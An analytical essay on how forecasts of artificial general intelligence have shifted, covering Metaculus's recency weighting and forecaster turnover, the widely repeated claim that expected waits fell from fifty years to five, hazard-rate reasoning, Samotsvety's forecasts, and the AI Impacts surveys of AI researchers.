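All of this assumes that forecasters read the criteria. Mathers and others suspected that many people instead enter a date for their own idea of AGI. Metaculus scores forecasts against the criteria, which gives forecasters a reason to read them, but a question like this may not resolve for many years.

Which edits matter depends on whether forecasters answer a question's criteria or its title. If they answer the criteria, retitling question 3479 made no difference, because its tests stayed the same, but forecasts on question 5121 aren't comparable before and after a change to its tests. If they answer the title, the changes to the tests don't matter, but the chart for question 3479 joins forecasts of "artificial general intelligence" to later forecasts of something "weakly general". Most people would expect a weakly general system to arrive earlier,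 so the new title alone could have moved the forecast date earlier.

In principle, the retitling could show whether forecasters were responding to the question's name or its tests, because Metaculus changed only the name. A sharp fall in the median just afterward would suggest that many had been responding to the name. But the possible dates for the change include the release of ChatGPT. The median for question 5121, which never had "weakly" added to its title, fell by about nine years between October 2022 and July 2023, so AI news alone could have greatly changed the median for question 3479.

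Users' comments on what might change the date give the skeptics some support. In March 2026, the page preserved by Longterm Wiki listed eight factors, with votes on how much each mattered. They included war over Taiwan, strong US regulation, a collapse in funding and AI agents reliably completing chains of more than 50 steps. None mentioned robots, although robotics was the obvious obstacle to passing the tests. The factor about agents concerns the kind of long-running work that the tests leave out. But most of the votes went to Taiwan and regulation, which would matter under any definition.

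Other forecasts give weak evidence for the opposite view. In October 2025 the median for Barnett's long Turing test was about four years earlier than the median for question 5121. People who read the criteria would have good reason to add several years for the requirement to assemble a model car. But people who went only by the title might also expect general AI to come some time after a machine that converses like a person.

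One critic thought that anyone who had read the criteria closely would have forecast a later date. A judge in the Turing test could ask how to make a chemical weapon, and any mainstream chatbot would reveal that it wasn't human by refusing. Others expected Metaculus's regular users to read the wording closely, since careful forecasters are used to questions whose conditions differ from their titles.

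People who quote the forecasts are less careful. Alexander observed that passing the tests in question 3479 would be easier than reaching full human-level intelligence, but a few paragraphs later he referred to users predicting "AGI by 2036". The Decoder wrote that weakly general AI should be able to do everything a typical college graduate finds easy, but the question requires only four specific tasks of that kind. It also described the robot in question 5121 as assembling "a car", without mentioning that the car is a model.

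## The changing group of forecasters on Metaculus

The people forecasting on Metaculus's AGI questions have changed since 2020, and this affects the combined forecast more than you would expect from headcounts alone, because Metaculus gives more weight to newer forecasts. It takes each person's latest forecast, orders these from oldest to newest, and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. It has used this formula since at least the early 2020s.

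With four forecasters, the newest forecast counts 2.7 times as much as the oldest, and the imbalance grows with the size of the group. Question 3479, on weakly general AI, had 1,531 forecasters at one count in December 2024. In a group that large, the newest 52 forecasts carry half the total weight and the newest 170 carry 90%, while the older half carries less than 0.001%. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that about √N people, or 39 in this case, must enter or update a forecast to substantially change the combined forecast of N people.

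For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus takes a weighted median of the forecasts. Wilson and Bash, who work for Metaculus, explain that for questions about dates or other quantities, the site averages forecasters' whole probability distributions. For a date question, the displayed median is the date by which the averaged distribution gives a 50% probability.

An old forecast therefore stays in the calculation but loses influence as newer ones arrive. Metaculus now also withdraws forecasts automatically, by default after 10% of the question's lifetime. Question 3479 is due to stay open from 2020 to 2200, so its default is 18 years. If Metaculus has moved the closing date of question 5121, the stricter AGI question, to 2079 along with its date scale, its default would be about six years. Either way, automatic withdrawal has probably had little effect so far.

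A forecaster can also restore an old forecast's weight. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* describes a button that enters the same forecast again as a new one. If many people who expect AGI to arrive late pressed it in the same week, the community prediction would shift to a later date even though nobody had joined or changed their mind.

Apart from these features, the method seems to have stayed the same since 2020. In 2024 Metaculus renamed the community prediction "recency_weighted" in the API for downloading its data, but didn't change how it is calculated. Bots don't count toward the community prediction by default.

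### How newcomers can move the date

Metaculus gives an example in which three people forecast a yes-or-no question and none of them changes their forecast. On the first day, Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the combined forecast is 70%. It falls to 60% when Cedar joins at 20%, then to 50% when Bailey withdraws.

New forecasters can also move a median date without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 60 people say AGI will arrive in 2060 and 40 say 2035. The median is 2060. If 30 newcomers then say 2035, 70 of the 130 forecasters give that date, so the median moves 25 years earlier, to 2035.

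With equal weights, 21 newcomers would have been enough, but with Metaculus's weights only four would be needed if the two original camps' forecasts were equally recent.

Real forecasters spread their probability over many years, which makes the jump smaller. Suppose the two camps hold these views, with the probability spread evenly between the dates shown:

| AGI has arrived by the end of | The 60 who expect it later | The 40 who expect it sooner, and the 30 newcomers |
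|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 20% | 50% |
| 2045 | 32% | 75% |
| 2060 | 50% | 90% |

The combined median for the original 100 people is in 2046. If everyone counted equally, adding the 30 newcomers would move it to 2043. But under Metaculus's formula, the newcomers would get 79% of the weight, which would move the median to 2037. If the original 100 then reaffirmed their forecasts, the median would return to 2046.

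### Who has forecast on the AGI questions

Metaculus's pages show how many people have forecast on each question, but not when each of them joined or last updated. These are the readings that include a headcount for at least one question:

| Date of reading | Forecasters, 3479 | Median, 3479 | Forecasters, 5121 | Median, 5121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 20 | About 2051 | | |
| July 2023 | 747 | January 2026 | | October 2031 |
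| About December 2024 | 1,554 | December 2026 | | |
| February 2025 | | | 1,499 | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | 1,674 | April 2027 | 1,741 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | About 1,700 | October 2027 | About 1,800 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | About 1,700 | June 2028 | About 1,900 | February 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | About 1,800 | September 2027 | About 1,900 | November 2030 |

The group of forecasters changed most while the forecast date for question 3479 moved about 25 years earlier. At least 97% of the people who had forecast by July 2023 were not among the first 20 or so. The original forecasters might have moved their dates as far as the combined date moved, but the chart would look much the same if they had never changed their forecasts and later forecasters had outweighed them.

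The median date sometimes moves later as new forecasters join. Just over half of the 1,531 people forecasting on question 3479 in December 2024 had joined since July 2023, and the median moved 11 months later over that period. Question 5121 gained 242 forecasters between February and August 2025, while its median moved more than two years later. If none of the existing forecasters had updated, those 242 would have had 95% of the weight in the median by August. Their actual share must have been smaller, but could still have been large enough to cause the whole shift.

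New forecasters could have caused the sharp fall in 2026, even though it looks like existing forecasters changed their minds. After June, the median for question 5121 moved earlier by more than two years, while the displayed number of forecasters stayed at about 1,900. Metaculus shows these counts only to the nearest hundred or so, so nearly 100 people could have joined without changing the displayed number. In a group of 1,900, the newest 59 forecasts carry half the weight.

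Turnover might also explain movements that don't match AI news. A commenter on the forum post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* noticed that the predicted date had drifted later throughout 2021 and then reversed around December. The commenter could think of several AI releases that would have justified a reversal from February 2022 onward, but none that would have justified one in December. An influx of new forecasters is one possible cause, though nobody seems to have checked.

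A comment on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* warns that community predictions on related Metaculus questions can be inconsistent because different users answer each one. The gap between questions 3479 and 5121 has narrowed recently, and some of that change could therefore come from differences between the two groups of forecasters.

### Separating newcomers from changes of mind

No public analysis appears to separate continuing forecasters from newcomers on either AGI question. The nearest substitute is the Metaculus Prediction, a second combined forecast that gave more weight to people with better track records. Metaculus stopped producing it in November 2024 but still displays the old values. In Metaculus's review of its record on AI, this forecast had an average error score of 0.103 on questions about dates and quantities, slightly worse than the community prediction's 0.096,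 so favoring people with good records did not help on those questions. That result does not show whether experienced forecasters expect AGI earlier or later than the rest, and a good track record does not mean that someone has been forecasting on a question since 2020.

Metaculus could settle the matter with its own records, since it needs the time of every forecast to calculate scores. For each of two dates, an analyst would count as active anyone who had entered, updated or reaffirmed a forecast in, say, the previous six months. People active at both dates are continuing forecasters, those active only at the later date are newcomers, and those active only at the earlier date are leavers.

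The analyst should then compare the average chance that each group gives to AGI by a fixed year, because averages divide neatly between groups and medians don't. With everyone weighted equally, the change in the overall average is the sum of three parts:

- the change among continuing forecasters
- the newcomers' share of the later group, multiplied by how far their average is above that of continuing forecasters at the later date
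- the leavers' share of the earlier group, multiplied by how far their average was below that of continuing forecasters at the earlier date

In the invented example, the average forecast for the chance of AGI by the end of 2045 rises from 49% to 55%. The continuing forecasters' average doesn't change, and nobody leaves. The newcomers are 30 of the 130 forecasters, and their average is 26 points higher than that of the others, which accounts for the full six-point rise.

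### A small team with named members

Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records on other subjects, has published two sets of AGI forecasts. In September 2022, the team gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and 73% by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2022). In January 2023, it gave 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2023). The members' eight median dates had an average of 2041 and a median of 2038. Two late dates, 2050 and 2060, raised the average.

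Samotsvety described the old figures as only "a bit lower" than the new ones, whereas 80,000 Hours describes the new dates as considerably earlier. The 80,000 Hours description fits the near term better. A straight line between the 2030 and 2050 figures gives a chance of about 50% by late 2042, and the team had previously given 32% for the 20-year period ending then.

The team had changed both its definition and its method of averaging. In 2022, AGI meant AI that transforms the world about as much as cheap substitutes for all human labor would. In 2023, it meant AI that could pass an adversarial Turing test against someone in the top 5% for general knowledge who could get help from experts. A system might pass such a test years before it transformed the economy, which would make the new date earlier. The team pointed out that a system might also be economically valuable long before it could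 fool determined judges, and members were told to follow the spirit of the definition.

The change in averaging method made almost no difference. In 2022 the team dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds, while the headline figures for 2023 are simple averages. Applying the 2022 method to the 2023 forecasts gives 82% by 2100 instead of 81%.

Changes in membership are harder to remove. The eleven forecasters in 2022 were Eli Lifland, who wrote that year's post, and the ten people thanked in it. The 2023 post lists eight anonymous forecasts and names ten people who forecast or joined the discussion. Eight of those ten had taken part in 2022, but Aaron Ho and Vidur Kapur had not. At least six of the eight forecasts must therefore have come from returning members, but readers can't match the forecasts to names or to earlier answers.

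In the forecasts published in 2022, nobody gave AGI more than an 80% chance of arriving by 2100. In 2023 three people did, at 87%, 91% and 93%. At most two of them were new, so at least one returning member raised their estimate by seven points or more. Even if the newcomers gave the two highest figures, the other six forecasts average 77%, above the 2022 average of 73%. But three people from the 2022 round are missing from the 2023 post, and if they were the most skeptical, their absence alone could have raised the average.

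Small differences in membership also affected the forecasts within the 2022 round. Samotsvety calculated a separate figure for the five members who had not been deeply involved in effective altruism, a movement much concerned with risks from AI, before they joined the team. These five gave AGI a 26% chance of arriving within 20 years, compared with 32% for the whole group, but their figure for arrival by 2100 was slightly higher than the group's.

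### Whether newcomers improve the forecast

Members of a fixed group may stop paying attention. Samotsvety revised its forecast because Epoch AI asked for an update. Its members said they had thought more about the subject since their earlier forecast and had spent significant time using the latest AI systems. Without the request, people could have kept citing the September figures as the team's view after its members had changed their minds. Forecasts from any selected group on Metaculus can go out of date in the same way. A commenter on *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, which compares the site's whole crowd with a few top forecasters, suggested that out-of-date forecasts from the top group might explain the result.

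Recency weighting favors people who have forecast lately, many of whom may have joined because they follow AI closely. But people who join because a new chatbot impressed them are probably more likely than average to expect AGI soon, and many may put little work into their answers. In Samotsvety's 2022 post, Lifland gave Metaculus's AI forecasts little weight partly for this second reason, guessing that fewer than 20% of the people making them had done work equivalent to reading one long report on AI risk. That is one person's guess, and Lifland co-founded another forecasting group, but Metaculus does let anyone with an account forecast.

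Newcomers can also see the current community prediction, which Metaculus hides only when a question first opens. If they enter a date close to it, their forecast gets a lot of weight but adds little independent information.

More sophisticated weighting would not solve this. *Kairosis* (2024) proposes a method that estimates when the distribution of forecasts last changed and gives most weight to forecasts made since then. This should remove stale forecasts faster after important news. But a sudden influx of people with different views would also change the distribution, and the method would then discount the forecasts of earlier participants.

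Newcomers who know more than existing forecasters can make the community prediction of when AGI will arrive more accurate, but they also make it harder to tell how much opinion has changed. Metaculus could test whether newcomers do know more by comparing their forecasts with those of longer-standing forecasters who updated in the same month. If both groups gave similar dates, any relevant news had probably reached everyone, and turnover would matter little. A lasting difference would mean that the predicted date depended on who was forecasting. A matched panel avoids this problem by surveying the same people each time.

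## The claim that forecasts fell from fifty years to five

In its March 2025 review of expert forecasts, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, wrote that the estimated wait for AGI on Metaculus had fallen from 50 years to five in four years. Benjamin Todd published the review, and this widely repeated claim concerns question 5121, the stricter one. The five-year figure was accurate for a few weeks in early 2025, but the 50-year figure did not come from that question.

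### Where the fifty came from

The fifty-year figure had appeared by January 2024 in *Big Ideas 2024* (2024), the annual research report of the American investment firm ARK Invest. A chart in the report uses Metaculus data to show the expected number of years until a general AI system. It gives an average of 80 years before OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and 50 years at the announcement. The expected wait then falls to 34 years around Google's demonstration of LaMDA 2, a conversational system, 18 around the launch of ChatGPT, and 8 after GPT-4. 80,000 Hours plots the same quantity and probably took its starting point from ARK.

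The first two figures can't be medians from question 5121, because Metaculus did not open it until August 2020. ARK explains in small print that some of its lines are estimates for the stricter benchmark, derived from forecasts on a weaker one, presumably question 3479. That question opened in January 2020, so the 80-year average covers about four months at most. The Decoder put the forecast for question 3479 at 2050 in early 2020, only 30 years away.

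ARK gives no formula for turning 30 years into 80 or 50, and the result depends heavily on the method. In July 2023, when both questions had medians, the median forecasts were two and a half years for the weaker target and a little over eight for the stricter one. Adding that gap of almost six years to the original 30 gives about 36 years for the stricter target in early 2020. Multiplying the 30 years by the ratio of the two 2023 forecasts gives 99 years.

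ARK's later figures match other records. Its 34-year wait, counted from May 2022, ends in 2056, close to the mid-2057 median The Decoder reported. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023) gives a 50% chance, as of November 2022, of AGI by 2040, which agrees with ARK's 18 years. ARK's 8 years in 2023 fits the July 2023 median of October 2031.

The best evidence of where forecasts on question 5121 started is a plot in the March 2023 forum post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. The post fitted a straight line to the forecasts and found that the predicted date had moved 5.5 years earlier with each passing year. At that rate, the predicted date would equal the current date in October 2025. Extended back to August 2020, the line gives a predicted date of about 2054, which was then 33 years away.

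The actual starting forecast was probably earlier than that. The plotted dates drifted later through 2021 and then dropped steeply, and a straight line fitted to points with that pattern tends to run above them at both ends. In March 2023 the line was near 2040, although the post gives the actual forecast as about ten years away, or around 2033.

### Where the five came from

A February 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) supports the five-year figure, with a median of April 2030. A slightly earlier date gives a longer forecast. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) gives a median of July 2031 at the start of 2025, which was six and a half years away.

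80,000 Hours calls the estimate a mean in its graph's caption and a median in the text. The five-year figure must be a median. In the February 2025 copy, a quarter of the probability lay after April 2038, including 1.7% after 2199, so the mean would have been more than seven years away even if all the probability fell on the earliest future dates that the published figures allow.

80,000 Hours has since updated the text to give a median of 2033 as of February 2026, which is seven years away, but the caption still gives five years. The updated text also includes the fact that the date had moved two years later in the past year.

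Sarma and colleagues repeat the claim in two places in their 2026 review for RAND, with different endpoints. In a footnote to the summary, they write that Metaculus estimates for both "weak" and "strong" AGI shifted from 50 years to "five years from 2025", which would be 2030. In the methods chapter, citing 80,000 Hours, they say the median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

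The footnote is wrong about the weaker question, for which the forecast was initially about 30 years away and had fallen to about two years by the start of 2025. The 2070 date looks like fifty years added to 2020, since nobody reported that median at the time. Sarma and colleagues had language models draft the text, and they state that each coauthor then reviewed every reference. That review would confirm that 80,000 Hours gives the figure of fifty, but not reveal that it began as an estimate for a question that didn't yet exist.

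### Calendar dates and years remaining

Someone who predicts 2050 in 2020, and still predicts 2050 in 2026, has gone from 30 years remaining to 24 without revising anything. The number of years the date itself moved earlier is the fall in years remaining minus the elapsed time.

By the claim's figures, the forecast wait for AGI fell by 45 years between 2020 and 2025. Five of those years had passed by 2025, so the forecast date moved 40 years earlier, from 2070 to 2030. If the starting point comes from the fitted line instead, the wait fell by about 28 years between August 2020 and February 2025. Four and a half of those years had passed, so the forecast date moved about 24 years earlier.

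| Forecast made | Median for question 5121 | Years remaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | About 2054, from the fitted line | About 33 | *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* |
| November 2022 | 2040 | About 18 | World Economic Forum |
| July 2023 | October 2031 | 8.3 | The Decoder |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 | Wiblin |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5.1 | Metaculus |
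| January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 | Wiblin |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 | About 4 | Metaculus |

The two measures also differ when a forecast slips. During 2025 the median date moved two years and four months later, but the wait grew by only one year and four months.

ARK's chart exaggerates the effect of passing time because it plots years remaining on a logarithmic scale, where each halving takes up the same height. Someone who predicted 2030 every year would be at ten years in 2020, five in 2025 and one in 2029. The line would fall more and more steeply, as if the forecaster were moving the date earlier at an increasing rate.

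Some people also extend the falling line into the future. ARK drew one extension for the case where forecasters keep making the same error. The forum post's line reached the present on October 9, 2025, and a second fit, using only forecasts since the start of 2022, reached it on October 31, 2023. Both dates passed without a system that met the criteria. How quickly people have revised a forecast is poor evidence of when the event will happen.

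### What an unchanged belief predicts

Comparing calendar dates removes the elapsed time, but an unchanged date usually doesn't mean an unchanged belief. If a forecaster gave AGI some chance of arriving between 2020 and 2026, and it did not arrive, she has to move that probability to later dates. Her median then moves later, even if she has learned nothing else.

The simplest case is a constant hazard, in which AGI is equally likely to arrive in any coming year, provided that it has not arrived already. If the rate is *h* per year, the chance that AGI has still not arrived after *t* years is e^(−*ht*). The median is the time at which this chance equals one half:

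*t* = ln 2 / *h* ≈ 0.693 / *h*

Suppose a forecaster's median in 2020 is 2050, which is 30 years away. Her rate is 0.693/30, or 0.0231, a chance of about 2.3% each year. If AGI has not arrived by 2026 and nothing else has affected her view, the chance for each coming year is still about 2.3%, so her median is still 30 years away, in 2056.

If she instead repeats her old answer of 2050, her median is now 24 years away. Her rate rises to 0.693/24, or 0.0289, which is a chance of about 2.8% each year. The new rate is 30/24, or 1.25, times the old one, so repeating the same date has raised her rate by 25%.

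The effect is larger for near dates. Someone who forecast 2030 in 2020 and still forecasts 2030 in 2026 has gone from a median of ten years to four years, which multiplies the rate by 2.5.

A constant hazard is also an innocent explanation for the saying that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, a pattern that Sarma and colleagues call "moving horizon" bias. A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard with a 20-year median would answer "20 years" every year without contradicting herself. She might be wrong about the hazard, but the receding date alone doesn't show that she is.

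Other beliefs produce different shifts. The general rule is to take the old forecast and find *p*, the probability it gave to the period that has now passed. The updated median is the date by which the old forecast gave a probability of (1 + *p*)/2. That is never less than 50%, so the passing of time without AGI can't by itself move a median earlier. These four forecasts all have a median of 2050 when made in 2020:

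| Forecast made in 2020 | Median in 2026 if AGI has not arrived |
|---|---|
| Bell curve around 2050 with a standard deviation of 10 years | 2050, about a month later than before |
| Even spread from 2020 to 2080 | 2053 |
| Constant chance each year | 2056 |
| Falling chance each year, with a 30/(30 + *t*) chance of no AGI after *t* years | 2062 |

The forecaster with the bell curve thought AGI before 2026 was very unlikely, so she learns almost nothing from its absence. The forecaster with the falling chance treats each year of waiting as evidence of a harder problem, and her predicted date moves two years later for every year that passes. A well-known rule of thumb behaves the same way. It assumes the search will last as long again as it already has. If the search began at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name, the rule gave a date of 2084 for AGI in 2020 and gives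 2096 in 2026.

In February 2025, forecasters on question 5121 gave a 25% chance of a qualifying system by October 2026. If none had appeared by then and their views were otherwise the same, the general rule would put their new median at the date by which they had previously given a 62.5% chance. That date lies between their old median of April 2030 and their 75% date of April 2038, probably in 2033 or 2034.

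The latest Metaculus median, November 2030, is seven months later than the median from February 2025, but about three years earlier than it would be if beliefs had not changed. Changes to the question and to the group of forecasters could explain part of that three-year difference.

### Which measure to use

Forecasts given as years remaining suit people who need to know how much time they have, such as a legislator drafting rules or a student choosing a degree. The number is only useful alongside the date of the forecast. If someone reads "five years away" in a text from early 2025 and counts from late 2026, they will overestimate the time left by more than a year and a half.

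Calendar dates are better for comparing forecasts made at different times, because they don't change as a text gets older and readers can check them against the original. They also give a cautious measure of how much forecasts have shortened, because when a median moves ten years earlier, it is at least ten years, and usually more, ahead of the date an unchanged belief would now imply.

Comparing the new forecast with an updated old one comes closest to measuring a change of mind, but it requires the whole distribution, or at least several points on it. If only the medians are available, the ratio of the two median waits is a rough substitute, exact only if the hazard rate is constant. By that measure, going from fifty years to five raises the rate tenfold, and the yearly chance of AGI rises from about 1.4% to 13%. Starting from the fitted line's 33 years, the rate rises six or seven times.

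When Metaculus's stricter question opened in August 2020, its median date was about 2054, or perhaps earlier. The median was April 2030 in February 2025, moved later to November 2033 by January 2026, and moved back to November 2030 later that year. The date is therefore about 23 years earlier than when the question opened, or somewhat less, whereas "fifty years to five" implies a shift of 40 years.

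## Identical questions to AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has the longest series of AGI forecasts based on nearly unchanged questions. Katja Grace led its surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and she and her colleagues compare the results. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists only new questions and minor edits to some task descriptions as changes over the years. Each survey also collects new answers, whereas a 2020 forecast on Metaculus can stay in the average for years.

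Baobao Zhang and others ran a survey in 2019, between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) says that Zhang's team reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so much of the 2019 data isn't directly comparable.

### What AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts asks a random subset of respondents about each of two end points. Both require machines to work "better and more cheaply than human workers", at every task for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and in every occupation for full automation of labor (FAOL). AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore work in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

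The two questions have different lead-ups. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science continues undisrupted. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents forecast when machines could do four specific jobs, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. These differences matter little for comparisons over time, because each question kept nearly the same form from one survey to the next.

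The first two surveys went to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of those who had published there in 2021, and 738 people took part, a response rate of 17%. In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML or three other conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI), or in the journal JMLR. It had 20,066 email addresses, of which 1,607 failed, and received 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses.

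### How the medians moved

To get a date for the whole group, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, a method that involves several judgment calls, as Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). These are the results:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% date | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, median | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
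| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| FAOL, 10% date | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, median | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Answers on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The counts for 2016 include some answers that the researchers later discarded as invalid. In an appendix, Grace and colleagues also give the 2016 median for FAOL as 2138.

The HLMI median moved 14 years earlier between 2016 and 2023, and 13 of those years came in the 14 months between the last two surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during those months. There was no comparable survey between 2016 and 2022, so the median may have stayed near 2060 throughout or moved away and returned.

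Opinion probably changed somewhat more before 2022 than the one-year difference suggests. If nobody's beliefs had changed, six years without HLMI should have pushed the dates later. A smooth curve through the 10% date and median from 2016, updated for those six years, gives a 10% date of about 2030 and a median of about 2065. The researchers surveyed in 2022 gave 2029 and 2060. Their median was about five years earlier than unchanged beliefs would imply, which is still a much smaller change than the one between 2022 and 2023.

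Unlike the median, the 10% date for HLMI was two years later in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 survey. Someone who followed only this figure would conclude that researchers had come to expect HLMI later. In 2016 researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, and seven of those years had passed by 2023.

The median for FAOL moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023, ending 20 years earlier than in 2016. The size of the reported shift therefore depends heavily on the starting survey. The 2016 and 2022 medians are based on only 97 and 202 answers. For an event more than a century away, a small difference in the probabilities people give can move the median by decades, so the later median in 2022 could easily be sampling noise. Grace and colleagues don't report a test of that change.

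Grace and colleagues tested the changes from 2022 to 2023 using Yuen's test, which compares averages after removing the highest and lowest answers. The test covers only the half of respondents who gave a number of years for each of three set probabilities. For HLMI, the difference was 12.5 years, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 (*p* = .0001). For FAOL, it was 37.5 years, with an interval from 13 to 62 (*p* = .0052). They describe the HLMI test as a comparison of predicted waits, so about a year of that difference may be time that passed between the surveys. Neither shift is likely to be due to chance, but the size of the FAOL shift is very uncertain.

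### Whether different respondents explain the shift

AI Impacts surveys a new group of researchers each time. Some have probably taken part more than once, but Grace and colleagues compare whole groups and don't follow individuals. The 2023 group gave earlier dates than the 2022 group, which suggests but doesn't show that individual researchers changed their minds.

Turnover matters most for comparisons with 2016. The typical respondent had worked in their area of AI for only five years, so many 2023 respondents can't have been in the field in 2016. This would distort the trend if newcomers expected HLMI earlier or later than more experienced researchers did. Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of time in the field on HLMI forecasts, but they had data from only about 200 people to test this.

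The last two surveys recruited from papers published in consecutive years, so the two groups should be more alike. The main difference is that the 2023 survey added four venues. To check the effect, Grace and colleagues compared the 58% of people in the 2023 sample who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with everyone else. The two groups' HLMI medians were only a quarter of a year apart, and the difference was less than half a year for most of the specific tasks.

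The two groups differed by 6.3 years on FAOL. People from the new venues made up only 42% of the sample, so including them could have moved the combined FAOL median by only about three years, a small part of the 48-year change.

Where respondents studied makes a larger difference. In 2023, those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and in all three surveys they expected it significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America. But raising their share of the sample by ten percentage points would bring the average forward by only about a year, so no plausible change in the mix of respondents could produce a 13-year shift.

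The remaining worry is that the 85% of people who didn't reply may differ from those who did. In a comment on Katja_Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum user called lilly argued that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Sarma and colleagues suggest that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

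AI Impacts took several steps to limit this problem. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It first offered $50 to some researchers and nothing to others, and when the paid group replied much more often, it offered everyone the money. It also compared public information on random samples of people who had and hadn't replied. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who hadn't. Researchers from Asia were also somewhat less likely to take part, which by itself would make the survey's HLMI date too late.

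Few respondents seem to have been enthusiasts, since only 7.6% said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI or something like it would arrive. The response rate was also higher than the 4% in a larger survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and others, published in 2025.

A bias that stays the same from one survey to the next affects both medians and largely cancels out in the difference between them. To create a false shift, the bias would have to change. ChatGPT might have changed it by making researchers who expected rapid progress more eager to answer. The response rate fell slightly between 2022 and 2023, but the mix of respondents could still have changed. The share of people who finished the survey after starting it also rose, from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023.

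### Forecasts for specific tasks

AI Impacts also asks when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a bestselling novel or building any LEGO set from its instructions. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Each respondent considers four tasks. In 2023, the survey collected about 250 estimates for each of 39 tasks.

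Thirty-two of those tasks had the same wording in 2022. The median dates moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was only 1.0 year earlier. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with 2016, the dates had moved later for 15 and earlier for three.

The forecasts for a few tasks changed more than the average suggests. Yuen's test found significant differences for seven of the 32 tasks, all of them toward shorter waits, when chance alone would produce one or two. Five of the seven involve language:

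- translating speech in a new language with the help of subtitled films
- transcribing speech in noisy surroundings
- answering open-ended factual questions
- answering questions that have no settled answer
- writing a bestselling novel or story

Forecasts for the novel differed most, by about six years. The other two tasks were reconstructing a video from a new angle and having a two-legged robot beat the fastest human runners over five kilometers. Forecasts for StarCraft, LEGO and laundry hardly changed. Researchers seem to have revised their dates mostly for the skills that chatbots had just displayed. The tests could have missed modest changes in other forecasts, because only a small part of the sample was asked about each task.

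Forecasts for the four jobs that respondents considered before the FAOL question also changed unevenly. All four forecast dates were earlier in 2023 than in 2022, but those for truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson were still later than in 2016. In the half of the sample that Grace and colleagues tested, the expected wait for a machine truck driver barely changed, while the wait fell by 3.5 years for a salesperson, six for a surgeon and 22 for an AI researcher.

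### Why the broad questions moved further

One could take all this to mean that researchers changed their minds about AI in general but not about much in particular. But the contrast comes partly from measuring the shifts in years. Someone who expects a task within five years can't bring the date forward by 13. The comparison looks different if one asks how much of the expected wait disappeared between the two surveys. The last two rows below use invented tasks whose dates moved one year earlier, the average shift:

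| Target | Wait in 2022 | Wait in 2023 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 37 years | 24 years | 35% |
| FAOL | 142 years | 93 years | 35% |
| A task ten years away in 2022 | 10 years | 8 years | 20% |
| A task five years away in 2022 | 5 years | 3 years | 40% |

On this scale, the 13-year shift for HLMI and the 48-year shift for FAOL are the same size. If AI has the same chance of arriving in each coming year, both shifts mean that researchers raised their estimate of this chance by about half. The average shift for tasks is comparable, depending on how far away researchers originally expected the task to be.

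The survey date also limits forecasts for near-term tasks. AI Impacts kept every task from 2016 on the list, even those that AI could arguably do already. A respondent who believes that AI can now transcribe speech as well as a person can't give a date earlier than the year of the survey, so the earliest possible answer gets later with each survey.

The passage of time probably also explains much of the slippage since 2016, because seven years without success push a forecast of a near date later but have much less effect on a median of 2061.

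However, how far away a milestone was can't fully explain how much its forecast moved. One of the 32 tasks is to generate and prove mathematical theorems that top journals would publish. In 2023 respondents expected AI to do this about 20 years after writing a bestselling novel and not long before HLMI, so the forecast had plenty of room to move earlier. Yet in the half of the sample that Grace and colleagues tested, the average wait differed from the 2022 figure by only about a month. The confidence interval for that difference extends about seven years in each direction, which just excludes even the smallest shift in the interval for HLMI. A machine that can do every task better than people must be able to prove theorems, so it is odd that the HLMI forecast moved so far and the theorem forecast hardly moved.

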